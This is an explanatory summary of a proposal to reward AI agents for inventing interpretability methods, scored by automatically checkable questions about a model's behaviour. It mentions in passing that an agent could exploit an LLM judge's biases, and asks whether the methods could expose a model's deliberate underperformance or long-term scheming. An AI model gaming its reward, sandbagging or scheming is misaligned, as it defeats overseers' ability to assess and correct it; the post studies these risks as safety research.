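1. A research agent invents an interpretability method and applies it once to a model. The output might be a dictionary of features or some new kind of description.
2. A second agent uses the output to answer questions about the model's behaviour. The research agent never sees these questions.
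3. A program compares the second agent's accuracy and computing time with what it achieves without the method.
4. The research agent receives a reward for the improvement and tries again.

In simplified form, the reward for one task is

$$R=\text{gain in accuracy}+\lambda\times\text{computation saved},$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much saved computation is worth. Including computation matters because the second agent could answer many of the questions without interpretability if it ran the model enough times.

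The questions should take a long time to answer by running the model, but a program should be able to check the answers. One example is which of 1,000 texts would most improve a model trained on it. Researchers can find the answer by trying every text, then use it to score any number of methods. If each trial took a minute, the search would take almost 17 hours, so a method that found the right text in ten minutes would receive a large reward. The post's author expects about 25 such tasks to be enough.

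The proposal rules out LLM judges as targets. An agent that optimises a judge's ratings may learn the judge's biases instead of how the network works. An answer found by trying every possibility has no such biases to exploit. But this restriction excludes some of the questions that matter most for safety. For instance, finding the situations in which a model behaves badly usually requires a judge to recognise the bad behaviour.

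A method could also earn the reward without helping anyone understand the model. The author estimates a 5% chance of a complete explanation and a 35% chance of a breakdown into parts that accounts for much of the model's performance. The author also estimates a 25% chance of a collection of specialised tools that offer no systematic insight, and a 15% chance of methods that beat interpretability without looking inside the model. One commenter pointed out that the procedure seems to train only the agent that produces the description, but a new kind of description may require a new way of using it.

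Even a useful breakdown might not help with the hardest safety questions. The author expects it to help distinguish deliberate underperformance from ordinary failure, because predicting how well a model could do with better prompts probably depends on similar structures. It is less promising for detecting a long-term scheme. If the scheme extends far beyond the length of any text used to develop the method, there is little reason to expect the method to capture it.
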